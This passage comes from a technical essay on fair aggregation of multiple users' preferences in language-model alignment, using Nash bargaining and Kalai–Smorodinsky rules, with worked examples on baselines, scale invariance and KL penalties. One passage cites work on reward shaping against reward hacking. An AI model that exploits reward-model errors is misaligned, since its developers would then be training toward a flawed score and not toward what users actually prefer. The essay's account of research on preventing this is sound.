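The inequality also guarantees each user a minimum gain. Under the policy that user 1 likes best among those that leave nobody below the baseline, the other users' terms in the sum can't be negative, so user 1's best gain divided by 8 is at most 3. With n users and lotteries allowed, each user therefore gets at least 1/n of the largest gain they could have without pushing anyone below the baseline. In the example, user 1 gets half of a maximum gain of 16, and users 2 and 3 each get two thirds of a maximum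 gain of 12/7.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses the same weights in a simpler setting, where each agent's utility is the probability that the policy picks one of that agent's favourite options. An agent's weight is one divided by this probability, and the value of moving probability to an option is the sum of the weights of the agents who favour it. The paper proves that the policy with the largest product of utilities is procedurally fair, as is the policy that gives each of N agents 1/N of the probability to place on a favourite.

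The rule is scale-invariant, but its result still depends on the shape of a user's rewards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* has two agents split a pie. The first agent's utility is its share, x. The second is risk-averse, and its utility is the square root of the remaining share, √(1 − x). The product x√(1 − x) is largest at x = 2/3, so the risk-averse agent gets only a third of the pie. Multiplying its utility by a hundred would not change the split. It gets less because the first bites bring most of the utility, and further bites add little in percentage terms. A user whose reward model levels off quickly would also get less, whether the levelling off reflects the user's taste or the way the reward model was trained.

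The result also depends on who counts as a user. Users 2 and 3 have identical rewards, so a developer might fit one reward model to both. The product then has two factors instead of three, and the best lottery becomes 5/6 B and 1/6 A. User 1's gain rises from 8 to 11, and the merged pair's falls from 8/7 to 11/12. Squaring the merged pair's gain in the product would restore the original answer. Zhong and colleagues, who give every party equal weight, call this a modelling and normative choice. It needs particular attention when the parties are groups of different sizes.

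### Training with a KL penalty

To train a policy on the Nash rule while keeping it close to the reference policy, a developer can maximise

log(V₁(π) − d₁) + … + log(Vₙ(π) − dₙ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Multiplying user 1's rewards by c adds log c to this expression for every policy, so the best policy stays the same and β doesn't need retuning. This works only with the logarithms. If the developer subtracted the penalty from the product itself, dividing user 1's rewards by ten would make the product ten times smaller but leave the penalty unchanged. The trained policy would then stay closer to the reference policy, even though only the scale of user 1's rewards had changed.

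Setting the derivative to zero gives the same kind of solution as for a single reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r₁(x, y)/g₁ + … + rₙ(x, y)/gₙ) / β) / Z(x)

Here gᵢ is user i's gain under π*. Each user's unit appears in both rᵢ and gᵢ, so it cancels. But π* appears on both sides of the equation, because the weights depend on its gains, which are unknown before training.

One way to handle this is to train on a weighted sum, measure the gains, reset the weights and repeat. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) use a related method that splits the maximisation of a non-linear combination of rewards into a series of subproblems, each of which uses only a weighted sum. The steps from one policy to the next have to be small. In the four-policy example, starting from B gives weights of 1/10, 1 and 1, and C then has the highest weighted sum, 3.6 against 3 for B. Moving all the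 way to C would put user 1 below the baseline, but moving a seventh of the way reaches the solution.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids repeated training. It replaces a welfare objective with a simpler one that has the same gradient at the current policy, limits the KL divergence from that policy, and calculates the adjusted policy directly. The simpler objective is a good approximation only near the current policy, so the limit on the divergence also keeps the approximation accurate.

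Using the reference policy as both the baseline and the starting point of training creates a further difficulty. Every gain is then zero at the first step, where the logarithm is minus infinity and the weights are infinite. Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, face this problem when they train small neural networks on several objectives at once. Their baseline is the set of losses at an approximate Nash equilibrium, a point at which no part of the network can reduce its own loss alone. (Nash's equilibrium and his bargaining solution are separate ideas.) They replace each gain g inside the logarithm with

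ε + log(1 + e^(κg)) / κ

where ε is a tiny constant and κ is 5. The replacement is always positive and close to g when g is large.

This keeps training stable but gives up some invariance, because κ and ε are in the units of the rewards. A gain of 1 enters the logarithm as about 1.001. If the same user's rewards were ten times smaller, the gain of 0.1 would enter as about 0.195, and the user would have about a third of the intended weight. At the first step, all gains are zero and every objective gets the same weight, so training initially follows the plain sum. A developer could restore the invariance by setting each user's ε in proportion to the spread of that user's rewards, and κ in inverse proportion.

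### One product for each prompt or one for the whole policy

The formulas so far average each user's reward over all prompts before multiplying. A developer could instead apply the rule to each prompt separately, with very different results.

Suppose two users disagree on two prompts, X and Y. On X, one answer gives user 1 nine points and user 2 nothing, while the other gives user 2 one point and user 1 nothing. On Y, the two users' scores are swapped. The baseline is zero for both.

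With a separate product for each prompt, the best policy for X gives user 1's preferred answer with the probability p that maximises 9p · (1 − p), which is one half. The same holds for Y. Each user then gets 4.5 points from one prompt and 0.5 from the other, for a total of 5. With one product for the whole policy, the best policy always gives user 1's preferred answer on X and user 2's on Y. Each user then gets 9 points, and the product of the totals rises from 25 to 81.

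The whole-policy product does better because it lets users trade prompts that matter little to them for prompts that matter a lot. But it also means user 2 never gets the answer they prefer on X. That seems harmless for matters of style, but less so if X is a request for medical advice and the answer that suits user 1 doesn't help user 2.

The whole-policy product also requires more of the reward models, because it compares user 1's nine points on X with the same user's one point on Y. Since users compare responses only within a prompt, the nine-to-one ratio is reliable only if user 1 chooses equally consistently on both prompts. If user 1 chooses carelessly on X, the fitted stakes on X will be too small. Separate products don't depend on this assumption, because rescaling a user's rewards for one prompt doesn't change the best policy for that prompt.

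However, using a separate product for each prompt gives each user more opportunities to block a change. Suppose the baseline policy picks each answer half the time, which gives each user a total of 5 points. On each prompt, any departure from an even split leaves one user worse off, so the per-prompt rule can't improve on the baseline. The whole-policy rule still gives each user 9 points.

A developer can also combine the rewards even earlier, for each response. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) merge the users' reward models into one and then train a policy on it. Doing this with a product would fail in the example, because every available answer gives one user nothing, so every product is zero. Compromises such as alternating between answers or trading prompts show up only in expected rewards.

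### An algorithm that learns the rewards first

Zhong and colleagues apply the whole-policy product when the rewards themselves have to be estimated from comparisons. They describe each prompt and response by d numbers, such as the last-layer output of a pretrained model. Each party's reward is a weighted sum of these numbers plus C₀, the constant that keeps every value positive. The parties' weights differ, but all of them are combinations of the same r patterns, with r much smaller than d. Each new party therefore adds only r unknown numbers. The method has three steps:

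1. Fit the shared patterns and every party's coefficients together, by maximum likelihood, on all the comparisons.
2. Around each party's estimate, draw a region that contains the true reward with high probability.
3. For each policy, take the lowest product that any rewards in these regions allow, and choose the policy for which this lowest product is largest.

Step 3 is the "pessimistic" part. Since the product rises with every party's value, the lowest product combines the lowest plausible value for each party. A policy scores poorly if it relies on responses that the comparisons hardly cover, even when its estimated reward is high.

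The main theorem limits how far the geometric mean of the parties' values can fall short of the best achievable one. With n comparisons for each of M parties, the shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

C\* · √((r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

The coefficient C\* measures how poorly the data cover the responses that the best policy would give. The second term in the brackets shrinks as parties join, because all parties' data help to learn the patterns. With 4,096 features, 5 patterns, 1,000 parties and δ = 0.05, the three terms add up to about 890, compared with around 4,096 when each party is fitted separately. Ignoring constants, the shared model needs a little over a fifth as many comparisons per party for the same guarantee. This advantage disappears with few parties or many patterns.

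Zhong and colleagues also show that no method can do better than a constant times C\*√(r/n) in the worst case, which leaves a gap of about √r even with very many parties. They also prove that the chosen policy is nearly efficient, meaning that no other policy can raise one party's value by more than a small percentage without lowering someone else's. This percentage is M times the bound above.

These guarantees do not solve the problem of units. The theory assumes that all parties choose with the same noise level and that their coefficients are of broadly similar size. It also multiplies raw values that include C₀, not gains over a baseline. Switching to gains over the reference policy would make pessimism harder to use, because the lowest plausible gain for a party with few comparisons might be negative under every new policy, and the rule would then have to keep the reference policy. The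 theorems also cover only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. In the four-policy example, a method limited to such policies would have to pick B instead of the lottery, although a policy for many prompts can come close to a lottery by treating different prompts differently.

The experiments are small simulations without a language model. The first has 3 prompts, 9 responses and 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences. Zhong and colleagues vary the minimum number of comparisons per party from 150 to 3,000 and repeat each setting 100 times. At every sample size, their method came closer to the best achievable Nash welfare than separate reward models or a single pooled model. The separate models improved with more data, but the pooled model stayed far from the best achievable welfare because no single reward can represent all three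 clusters. The policy chosen by their method also had a higher average reward than the pooled model's policy, and a higher reward for the worst-off party.

### Language-model experiments with a Nash objective

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 train language models on objectives named after Nash, but they differ in who the parties are and in what they multiply. (Nash learning from human feedback is something else again, a search for the equilibrium of a two-player preference game.)

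*TriAlign* (2026) comes closest to the problem of many users. It maximises the logarithm of the product of (Rᵢ + ε) across social groups, where Rᵢ is a group's raw return and ε is a small constant. It uses this objective because maximising the average return may favour the majority or the groups that the model already serves well. The training signal does subtract a baseline, but this is the average value across all groups, not what each group would have without the new policy.

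*GTAlign* (2025) also uses raw scores, but for only two parties, the user and the model. It rewards a response with the geometric mean of a user-welfare score and a model-welfare score. The model-welfare score is a weighted sum, with 40% for answer quality and 20% each for format, length and a measure of payoffs. The designers set the scales of both scores, so the units are known and scale invariance matters less than it would for rewards fitted to choices.

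Multiplying raw rewards uses zero on each user's scale as the baseline. In the four-policy example, the raw products are 4 for R, 45 for A, 56 for B and 0 for C. Adding 20 to all of user 1's rewards changes the products to 24, 90, 136 and 180, so C wins instead of B. A shift in one user's rewards can therefore change which policy an objective like TriAlign's selects, while a change of unit has almost no effect on the choice as long as ε is small.

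Other papers use true gains but measure them from a different starting point. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) runs a method called Nash-MTL on top of GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The parties are training objectives. At every step, the method looks for a combined update Σ αₘgₘ of the objectives' gradients gₘ such that

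αₘ · (gₘ · Σ αₖgₖ) ≈ 1 for every objective m

The expression in brackets is, to a first approximation, how much the update improves objective m, so each weight is again one divided by a gain. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining*, use the same equation to merge specialised parts of a model and explain that the baseline is making no update.

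Such a method is scale-invariant at each step, except for the upper and lower limits that the first paper puts on the weights for numerical stability. However, the baseline moves with the model, so an objective that has already improved a great deal is treated the same at the next step as one that hasn't improved at all. Applied to users, the method would divide the gains from each step fairly, but the total gains over the reference policy might still be unfair.

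*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses Nash bargaining explicitly for its scale invariance and symmetry, but the bargaining parties are the sentences of a single response. The method divides one reward among the sentences according to their estimated contributions, so there is no conflict between users to resolve.

None of these experiments trains a language model on the product of users' gains over the reference policy, and such a run is hard to find elsewhere. The nearest match is the work of Foglia and colleagues, who trained networks to solve a fluid equation and to generate images. On the fluid equation, their method beat several established ways of balancing objectives. However, its baseline was a training equilibrium rather than a reference policy, and its parties had no preferences.

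Results on a different approach suggest that such a run should measure how much errors in the estimated gains change users' weights. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, train on a weighted sum of stakeholders' satisfaction. They fix the weights before scoring any response because language models acting as judges changed the weights when the same travel plan was reworded. With eight stakeholders, these changes typically moved a plan's score by 14% of the spread between scores, although the weights varied by only about 11%. A Nash objective can't fix its weights in advance, since they depend on the gains. Rewording would not affect the weights if the reward models ignored it, but errors in the estimated gains would. Estimating a user's gain at half its true value doubles that user's weight, and this is most likely to happen early in training, when the gains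 are still small compared with the measurement errors.

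## How the choice of baseline changes the result

The Nash rule needs no common unit, but it does need a baseline for every user, and moving the baseline can change the chosen policy. In the four-policy example, take the lotteries that pick C with probability q and B otherwise. If the baseline gives user 1 a reward of d₁ and users 2 and 3 a reward of d each, the gains are 14 − 14q − d₁ for user 1 and 2 + q − d for each of the others. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the product to zero gives

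q = d/3 − d₁/21

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. A higher baseline for user 1 makes C less likely, and a higher baseline for the other two makes it more likely. One extra point in user 1's baseline raises user 1's final reward by two thirds of a point, even though the policies themselves are the same as before. The rule gives more to people who would do well without an agreement.

| Baseline | Baseline rewards (users 1, 2, 3) | Probability of C | Final rewards (users 1, 2, 3) |
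|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on each user's scale | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 14, 2, 2 |
| The reference policy R | 4, 1, 1 | 1/7 | 12, 2.14, 2.14 |
| Each user's worst policy | 0, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 9.33, 2.33, 2.33 |
| A random user's favourite | 6.67, 2.5, 2.5 | 65/126 | 6.78, 2.52, 2.52 |

In every row, adding any chance of A or R would lower the product, so these lotteries are the best over all four policies. User 1's final reward is about twice as high in the top row as in the bottom row.

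### The reference policy and a refusal

Users' comparisons between responses are enough to estimate how a candidate policy's reward differs from that of the reference policy, R. The developer samples responses from both policies for the same prompts, scores them with a user's reward model and averages the differences. Any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels when the scores are subtracted. The users' comparisons need to cover the sort of responses that R gives, or the estimate may be inaccurate.

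R is the developer's fallback more than the users'. If preference training fails, the developer still has the reference model and could release it. Most users have never had access to it and would go back to an older assistant, a rival product or a search engine.

R may favor some users over others. A model that learned mostly from text by people with user 1's tastes will probably suit user 1, and the Nash rule then carries that advantage into the final result. If R gave user 1 a reward of 10 instead of 4, the best lottery would be 7/9 B and 2/9 A. User 1's final reward would rise from 12 to 15.3, and the others' would fall from 2.14 to 1.89. Preference data can also shape the reference model. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) followed standard practice and fine-tuned their reference model on the preferred responses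 from a set of helpfulness comparisons, so the annotators influenced the baseline before the main training began.

A refusal looks like a more neutral baseline because no user gets an answer. Wang and colleagues use variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference response when they train for harmlessness. Placing a refusal on a user's scale requires data that compares refusals with real answers. Without those comparisons, the reward model has to extrapolate from other kinds of text.

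A refusal can harm some users much more than others. Suppose user 1 asks urgent questions and can't get answers elsewhere, so a policy that refuses every request gives user 1 a reward of −10. Users 2 and 3 each get 1 from that policy, the same as from R. The formula then gives C a probability of 17/21, and user 1 gets 2.7, less than the 4 that R would have given. A refusal baseline favours people who can easily do without the model, and it doesn't guarantee anyone at least the reward they would get from the reference policy.

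Statisticians have a similar default baseline. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) choose one predictor for several groups and measure each group's improvement over a baseline that ignores the individual's details, such as the average outcome or the most common class. In their classification example, the baseline predicts the overall rate of positive cases for everyone. This is already a reasonable guess for groups whose own rate is close to the overall rate, and a large group pulls the overall rate towards its own.

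### The worst policy and a random user's favourite

The worst-policy baseline gives each user the reward of the policy they like least. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) call this the anti-utopia point in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They apply the Nash rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories take the place of users, and the rule raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it. The anti-utopia point needn't be an available outcome. In the four-policy example, user 1's worst policy is C and the other two users' worst is R, so no policy gives all three their worst reward, and the baseline is not what they would get if they failed to agree.

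With a short menu of options, a developer can find each user's worst reward directly from the reward models. Finding it over every possible policy is much harder, because the worst response is text that people have rarely if ever compared with other responses, and the reward model is least reliable there. One way to limit the search is to consider only policies near the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes alignment methods as choosing from a KL ball, the set of policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most some bound. Which policy in the ball is worst for a user doesn't depend on the unit of that user's rewards, but it does depend on the reference policy and the bound.

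This baseline disadvantages anyone who considers one option much worse than the rest. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which a philanthropist divides credence between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The philanthropist has applications to fund cash transfers, vegan leaflets, the local eradication of a disease, and random chemical tests on rats.

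| Application | Value if all creatures count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiments, the worst values are 10 and 0. At equal credence, disease eradication wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, against zero for the other two options. Adding the rat experiments changes the worst values to −50 and 0. Cash transfers then win with 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication, so an option that nobody would fund has changed the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it very plausible that such an option should make no difference. They suggest taking the worst values only from efficient options, meaning those for which no alternative is better for one party without being worse for another.

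The same correction changes the result in the four-policy example, because A and B are both better than R for every user. Leaving R out raises the worst reward of users 2 and 3 from 1 to 1.5 and the probability of C from 1/3 to 1/2. It also requires the developer to know which policies are efficient before setting the baseline.

In the last row of the table, the baseline is what would happen if a randomly chosen user decided alone. User 1 would pick A and the others C, so the baseline is a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C. Without a menu, finding each user's favourite takes a separate training run, which the developer should limit by a fixed KL bound. With the usual KL penalty, a user with rewards ten times as large would get a favourite further from R, so the baseline would depend on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. If two policies tied as user 1's favourite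 and the other users weren't indifferent between them, the baseline would also depend on which one user 1 happened to pick.

A random draw is a real fallback only if someone would actually hold one. Its appeal is that every user starts with the same chance of deciding. Large groups with similar tastes benefit, because each additional member raises the chance of their shared favourite. If the developer merged users 2 and 3 into one party, A and C would be equally likely at the baseline, and the probability of C in the final lottery would fall from about 0.52 to 0.27.

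In the example, the random-user baseline almost determines the outcome. Only lotteries with a probability of C between 0.5 and about 0.524 leave everybody at or above it, and the best of these gives user 1 a gain of 1/9 and the others 1/63. Small errors in the reward models would outweigh gains of that size. The possible gains over this baseline may be larger with real users. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports that letting a random person decide reduces welfare by 26.0% on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences. That figure measures total welfare, so recovering part of the loss may require making some people worse off.

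When there are only two policies and users disagree about them, the worst-policy baseline gives the same result as the random draw. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this for two theories. If A and C are the only policies, and p is the probability of A, user 1 gains 20p over the worst policy and the others gain 1.5(1 − p) each. The product of these gains is largest at p = 1/3, which is also the chance of drawing user 1.

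### A constant added to everyone's rewards

A developer can avoid choosing a baseline policy by adding a constant to everyone's rewards, large enough to make them all positive, and then multiplying them. Zhong and colleagues do this with a constant C₀. If weights have length at most B and features have length at most L, each party's reward before adding C₀ lies between −BL and BL, so they require C₀ to exceed BL.

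Adding a constant C₀ to each user's value doesn't affect how that user compares outcomes, but it does affect the product of the values. Multiplying V₁ + C₀, V₂ + C₀ and V₃ + C₀ is the same as multiplying the users' gains over an imaginary outcome that gives each of them −C₀. We can't infer this baseline from the users' choices, and it isn't any user's fallback. Since C₀ can change which policy is chosen, Zhong and colleagues state their guarantees for a fixed C₀.

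Here are the products in the four-policy example, without lotteries:

| Policy | C₀ = 0 | C₀ = 10 | C₀ = 10, user 1's rewards divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | 1,694 | 1,258 |
| A | 45 | **3,968** | 1,587 |
| B | **56** | 3,456 | 1,642 |
| C | 0 | 1,690 | **1,690** |

Changing the constant C₀ from 0 to 10 changes the choice from B to A. Dividing user 1's rewards by ten then changes it to C, so a raw product isn't scale-invariant when C₀ is positive. This happens because C₀ stays the same size when the rewards shrink. With C₀ = 0, the division would not change the choice.

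A also wins on the plain sum before the division, and C wins on it after. The product responds to percentage changes, and when every value is close to a large constant, one point is nearly the same percentage for every user, so the ranking approaches that of the sum as the constant grows. In the example's original units, A wins for every constant above about 1.3, and a bound that covered user 1's reward of 20 would require a constant above 20.

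The extra weight the product gives to users with small gains shrinks in the same way. In Zhong and colleagues' example with two parties, the compromise gives each party ½, and the two extremes give one party 1 and the other 0. The product is 0.25 for the compromise and 0 for either extreme. Adding 10 to every reward changes these products to 110.25 and 110, so the compromise is only slightly ahead.

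To restore invariance, the developer would have to scale the constant with each user's rewards. Such a constant, for example the negative of the user's reward from R, is equivalent to one of the other baselines.

### Baselines that leave no room for agreement

A bargaining problem must have at least one outcome that gives every party no less than the baseline. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) state this feasibility condition explicitly in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*. The reference policy always meets it if the developer can keep R, but other baselines may not. If user 1 had a personal model as good as A, and the others had models as good as C, the baseline would be 20, 3 and 3, which no shared policy can match. The random-user baseline also fails if the developer has to pick a single policy, because A and B give users 2 and 3 less than 2.5,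 and C gives user 1 less than 6.67.

A feasible baseline can still block every change. If the developer's existing model were A, the rule would keep A however much users 2 and 3 wanted to move, because user 1 likes A best and would lose under any other policy. If the existing model were B, the rule would keep B, even though nobody likes it best, because every move from it hurts somebody. If it were C, the rule would keep C. Three developers with the same users and options but different existing models would therefore each keep the model they started with.

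If one user is already as well off as possible at the baseline, the product of gains is zero for every permitted policy, including any that would help other users without making anyone worse off. The natural fix is to leave this user out of the product but still require that they don't lose.

Blocking becomes more likely as the number of users grows. If a new policy independently had a 5% chance of making each user worse off, the chance that none of 100 users lost would be about 0.6%. Averaging over many prompts can let the developer make up for a user's losses on some prompts with gains on others, and combining users into groups reduces the number of vetoes. But a group average can hide losses to some members, so grouping also weakens the protection the baseline was meant to give.

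Another response is to ask users for limited concessions. Zhao and colleagues score sets of solutions to problems with several decision makers, and they assign each party a concession rate, which is how much deviation it will accept. The idea also applies to policies. If A is the existing model and user 1 gives up a fifth of the distance between A and C, user 1's baseline falls from 20 to 16. The best lottery is then 5/9 A and 4/9 B. User 1 gets 17.3 and the others rise from 1.5 to 1.72. The result doesn't depend on user 1's unit, because the concession is a fraction of user 1's own range, but someone still has to decide what fraction is reasonable to ask for.

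### A penalty in place of a veto

Wang and colleagues use a reference response without giving anyone a veto. They replace each reward with

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

where r_ref(x) is the reward of a reference response to prompt x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that the person prefers the new response to the reference response. They call a response "good" if it wins this comparison. Training on u with a KL penalty gives a policy in which each response's original probability is multiplied by a power of its chance of being good.

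With several reward models, the method adds the transformed rewards. If the judgements are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good by every criterion. In the paper, the reward models score helpfulness and harmlessness, but a developer could instead use one reward model per user.

One response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both counts, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards have the same sum. The transformed rewards favour the first by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8, because a high probability on one count can't fully make up for a low one on the other.

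Far above the reference, further improvements add almost nothing. Wang and colleagues compare responses with a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. Raw rewards would make the second about ten times as likely relative to the first, while transformed rewards would make it only 1.01 times as likely. Far below the reference, each point of lost reward lowers the transformed reward by about one point, so the penalty can be large but stays finite, whereas the logarithm in the Nash rule falls to minus infinity as a gain approaches zero. The reference can therefore be set high. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues draw 64 responses to each prompt from the model before preference training and set the reference at their 85th percentile.

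Losses are tolerable because the function contains a fixed unit, and that brings the scale problem back. Treat each policy in the four-policy example as a single response, with R as the reference, and multiply the values of σ(gain):

| Policy | Original rewards | User 1's rewards divided by twenty |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| A | 0.387 | 0.267 |
| B | **0.534** | 0.333 |
| C | 0.014 | **0.349** |

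B wins at first, but C wins after the division, even though user 1 still prefers R to C. When all gains are small, log σ is nearly linear, so the rule ranks policies by the sum of the gains. When all gains are large, whether positive or negative, the rule ranks policies by the total amount by which users fall short of the reference.

This scale is less arbitrary than C₀ because σ(gain) predicts how often the user would choose the new response, which a developer can check. But the scale measures how consistently the user chooses, so careless answers from user 1 would weaken user 1's objection to C.

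*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and trains on σ(r − r_ref) itself. Added across users, this is the expected number who would choose the new response over the reference. However bad a user's loss is, it can lower this total by at most 0.5. In a test with a small language model and a single reward model, the plain sigmoid reached a length-controlled win rate of 70.8% against the model before preference training, compared with 47.6% for the log-sigmoid and 0.1% for unshaped rewards. This is evidence about preventing a policy from exploiting errors in one reward model, but not about whether the plain sigmoid is a good way to combine several users' rewards. For that purpose, the log-sigmoid's steeper penalty for losses is an advantage.

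Foglia and colleagues replace each gain with a positive quantity, which behaves much like the log-sigmoid when a user falls below the baseline. The objective stays defined and falls by roughly κ for each point of loss.

### Real fallbacks and moral starting points

In ordinary bargaining, the baseline is what each party can get without a deal, so a seller who can get £100 elsewhere won't accept £90. Theorists call this the threat point, and they have long disagreed about what it should be when nobody can walk away. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) gives the example of two roommates in the only available flat in town, who still have to live together if they can't agree on house rules. A theorist then has to put a number on how well each of them would do without an agreement. Vartiainen complains that writers on arbitration typically don't explain why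 their chosen disagreement point would come about if the parties disagreed.

One approach derives the fallback from the available outcomes. Esteban and Sákovics do this with a disagreement function, which assigns a disagreement point to every set of feasible outcomes. Foglia and colleagues similarly compute a competitive equilibrium and use it as the starting point for bargaining. Both methods suit parties who would act on their own if talks failed. But when users of a shared language model disagree, the developer decides what they get. By choosing the fallback, the developer therefore also chooses how much leverage each user has.

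Vartiainen instead selects the solution and the reference outcome together. For two players, he extends Nash's axioms to pairs of outcomes and proves that only one rule satisfies them. The rule chooses the two available outcomes for which the product of the players' gains from one to the other is largest. If users 2 and 3 count as one party, this selects R as the reference outcome, and 5/6 B and 1/6 A as the solution. The developer no longer picks the reference outcome directly, but adding a terrible option can change it. If the options also include a policy that writes gibberish, with rewards of −20 for user 1 and 0 for the combined party, the gibberish becomes the reference outcome and the solution changes to 11/14 B and 3/14 C. A language model can always produce gibberish, so the result would depend on whether someone thought to list it.

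Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that moral theories bargain only in a metaphorical sense, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They instead look for a baseline that makes the whole method give satisfactory answers. Besides the worst options and the random draw, they mention doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) proposes that each theory start with a share of the person's resources proportional to the person's credence in it, and bargain from there. For a shared model, the closest equivalent is to give each user control over an equal share of the responses, which on average is the same as the random draw.

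The case for a real fallback is that people can hold the developer to it. If the new model serves them worse than the one they have, they have a specific complaint and may leave. The case against is that good fallbacks are unevenly distributed. A user who can pay for a rival assistant has a high baseline, and someone who depends on the free model has a low one, so the Nash rule gives more to the user who needs it less. This is reasonable in a forecast of what negotiators would agree to. As a standard of fairness it needs a separate argument, which bargaining theory doesn't supply. (Real fallbacks are also private information, which gives users a reason to overstate them.)

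A moral baseline avoids rewarding existing advantages, but critics could call it circular. If we pick the baseline because we like the resulting policies, our judgement is already in the baseline and the bargaining adds little. This objection is fair when someone picks a baseline for a single decision. It is much weaker if the developer commits to one baseline before seeing the results and keeps it for later models, because the method will then sometimes give answers that the developer would not have chosen. Requirements such as ignoring inefficient options also rule out some baselines without reference to any particular result. Even so, bargaining is not clearly better than the alternatives. The 2019 preprint tentatively ranked it below one version of maximising expected moral value, and the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, calls the comparison an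 open question.

The strongest objection to using R as the baseline is that it treats whatever R happened to learn in training as something users are entitled to. Choosing another baseline would not remove R's influence, because the KL penalty also keeps the policy close to R. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes the usual training objective as combining a preference based on reward with a preference for the reference policy, almost as if R were another party. A developer worried about bias in R therefore has to consider the strength of the penalty as well as the baseline.

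A developer can guarantee that nobody will lose from the training, as defenders of R may want, without measuring gains from R. It can use R only as a floor, ruling out policies that leave anyone below it, and measure gains from a starting point that seems fairer. The floor wouldn't exclude any lottery in the table at the start of this section, since each leaves all three users better off than R. Using R only as a floor protects existing users without also giving the best-served among them extra weight in dividing the gains. It doesn't prevent blocking, since a floor set at A would still rule out any move away from A.

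## Rules that use each user's best and worst policy

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also measures gains from a baseline, but it compares each user's gain with the largest gain that user could have had. Let dᵢ be user i's baseline reward, and let bᵢ be the highest expected reward that user i can get from any lottery that leaves nobody below the baseline. The rule gives every user the same fraction t of their best gain,

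(Vᵢ(π) − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ) = t for every user i

and makes t as large as possible.

In the four-policy example with R as the baseline, user 1's best gain is 16, from A. Users 2 and 3 would each gain 2 from C, but C leaves user 1 below R. Their best permitted option is a lottery with a 2/7 chance of B and a 5/7 chance of C, which leaves user 1 exactly at R and gives the other two 12/7 each. If the final lottery picks B with probability p and C otherwise, equal fractions require

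(14p − 4) / 16 = (2 − p) / (12/7)

so p = 34/35. User 1 gains 9.6 and the others gain about 1.03, which is 60% of the best gain in each case. The Nash rule gave user 1 half of their best gain and the others two thirds of theirs.

A developer who has to pick a single policy usually can't make the fractions equal, but can pick the policy with the highest minimum fraction. Here that policy is B, with 62.5% for user 1 and 58% for the others.

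The lottery depends on how the best gain is defined. If the full gain of 2 from C counted as the best gain for users 2 and 3, even though C puts user 1 below R, the lottery would change to 10/11 B and 1/11 C.

### What the rule gives up

Multiplying user 1's rewards by ten multiplies both the gain and the best gain by ten, so the fraction stays the same. A constant added to the rewards cancels in both differences. The rule is therefore scale-invariant, although *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* claims that the rule trades invariance for monotonicity.

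The paper's pie example, in which the two agents have utilities of x and √(1 − x), shows the mistake. Each agent's maximum utility is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets x = √(1 − x), and the first agent gets about 0.618 of the pie. If we multiply the second agent's utility by 100, its maximum becomes 100, so its fraction of that maximum is still √(1 − x) and the split doesn't change. The egalitarian rule, which maximises the smallest raw gain, does depend on the units. It gives the same split in the original units, but after the multiplication it would leave the second agent about a ten-thousandth of the pie.

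The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates contraction consistency, Nash's condition about removing options. In the four-policy example, the winning lottery never selects A, but A determines user 1's best gain. Removing A lowers that best gain from 16 to 10 and changes the lottery to about 79% B and 21% C. User 1's gain from the lottery then drops from 9.6 to about 7.1. The Nash rule picks B with probability 6/7 whether or not A is available.

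Both answers have some merit. A user who could have had much more arguably has a stronger claim, but a developer could raise user 1's share by training a policy that user 1 loves without ever deploying it.

### Monotonicity

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace contraction consistency with a monotonicity axiom for two parties. Suppose the options change so that, whatever the first party gets, the second can get at least as much as before. If the first party's best possible gain stays the same, the axiom requires that the second party end up no worse off. According to a review of *Partially monotonic bargaining solutions* (1987), the Nash rule violates a requirement of this kind, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule was the only known solution that met it.

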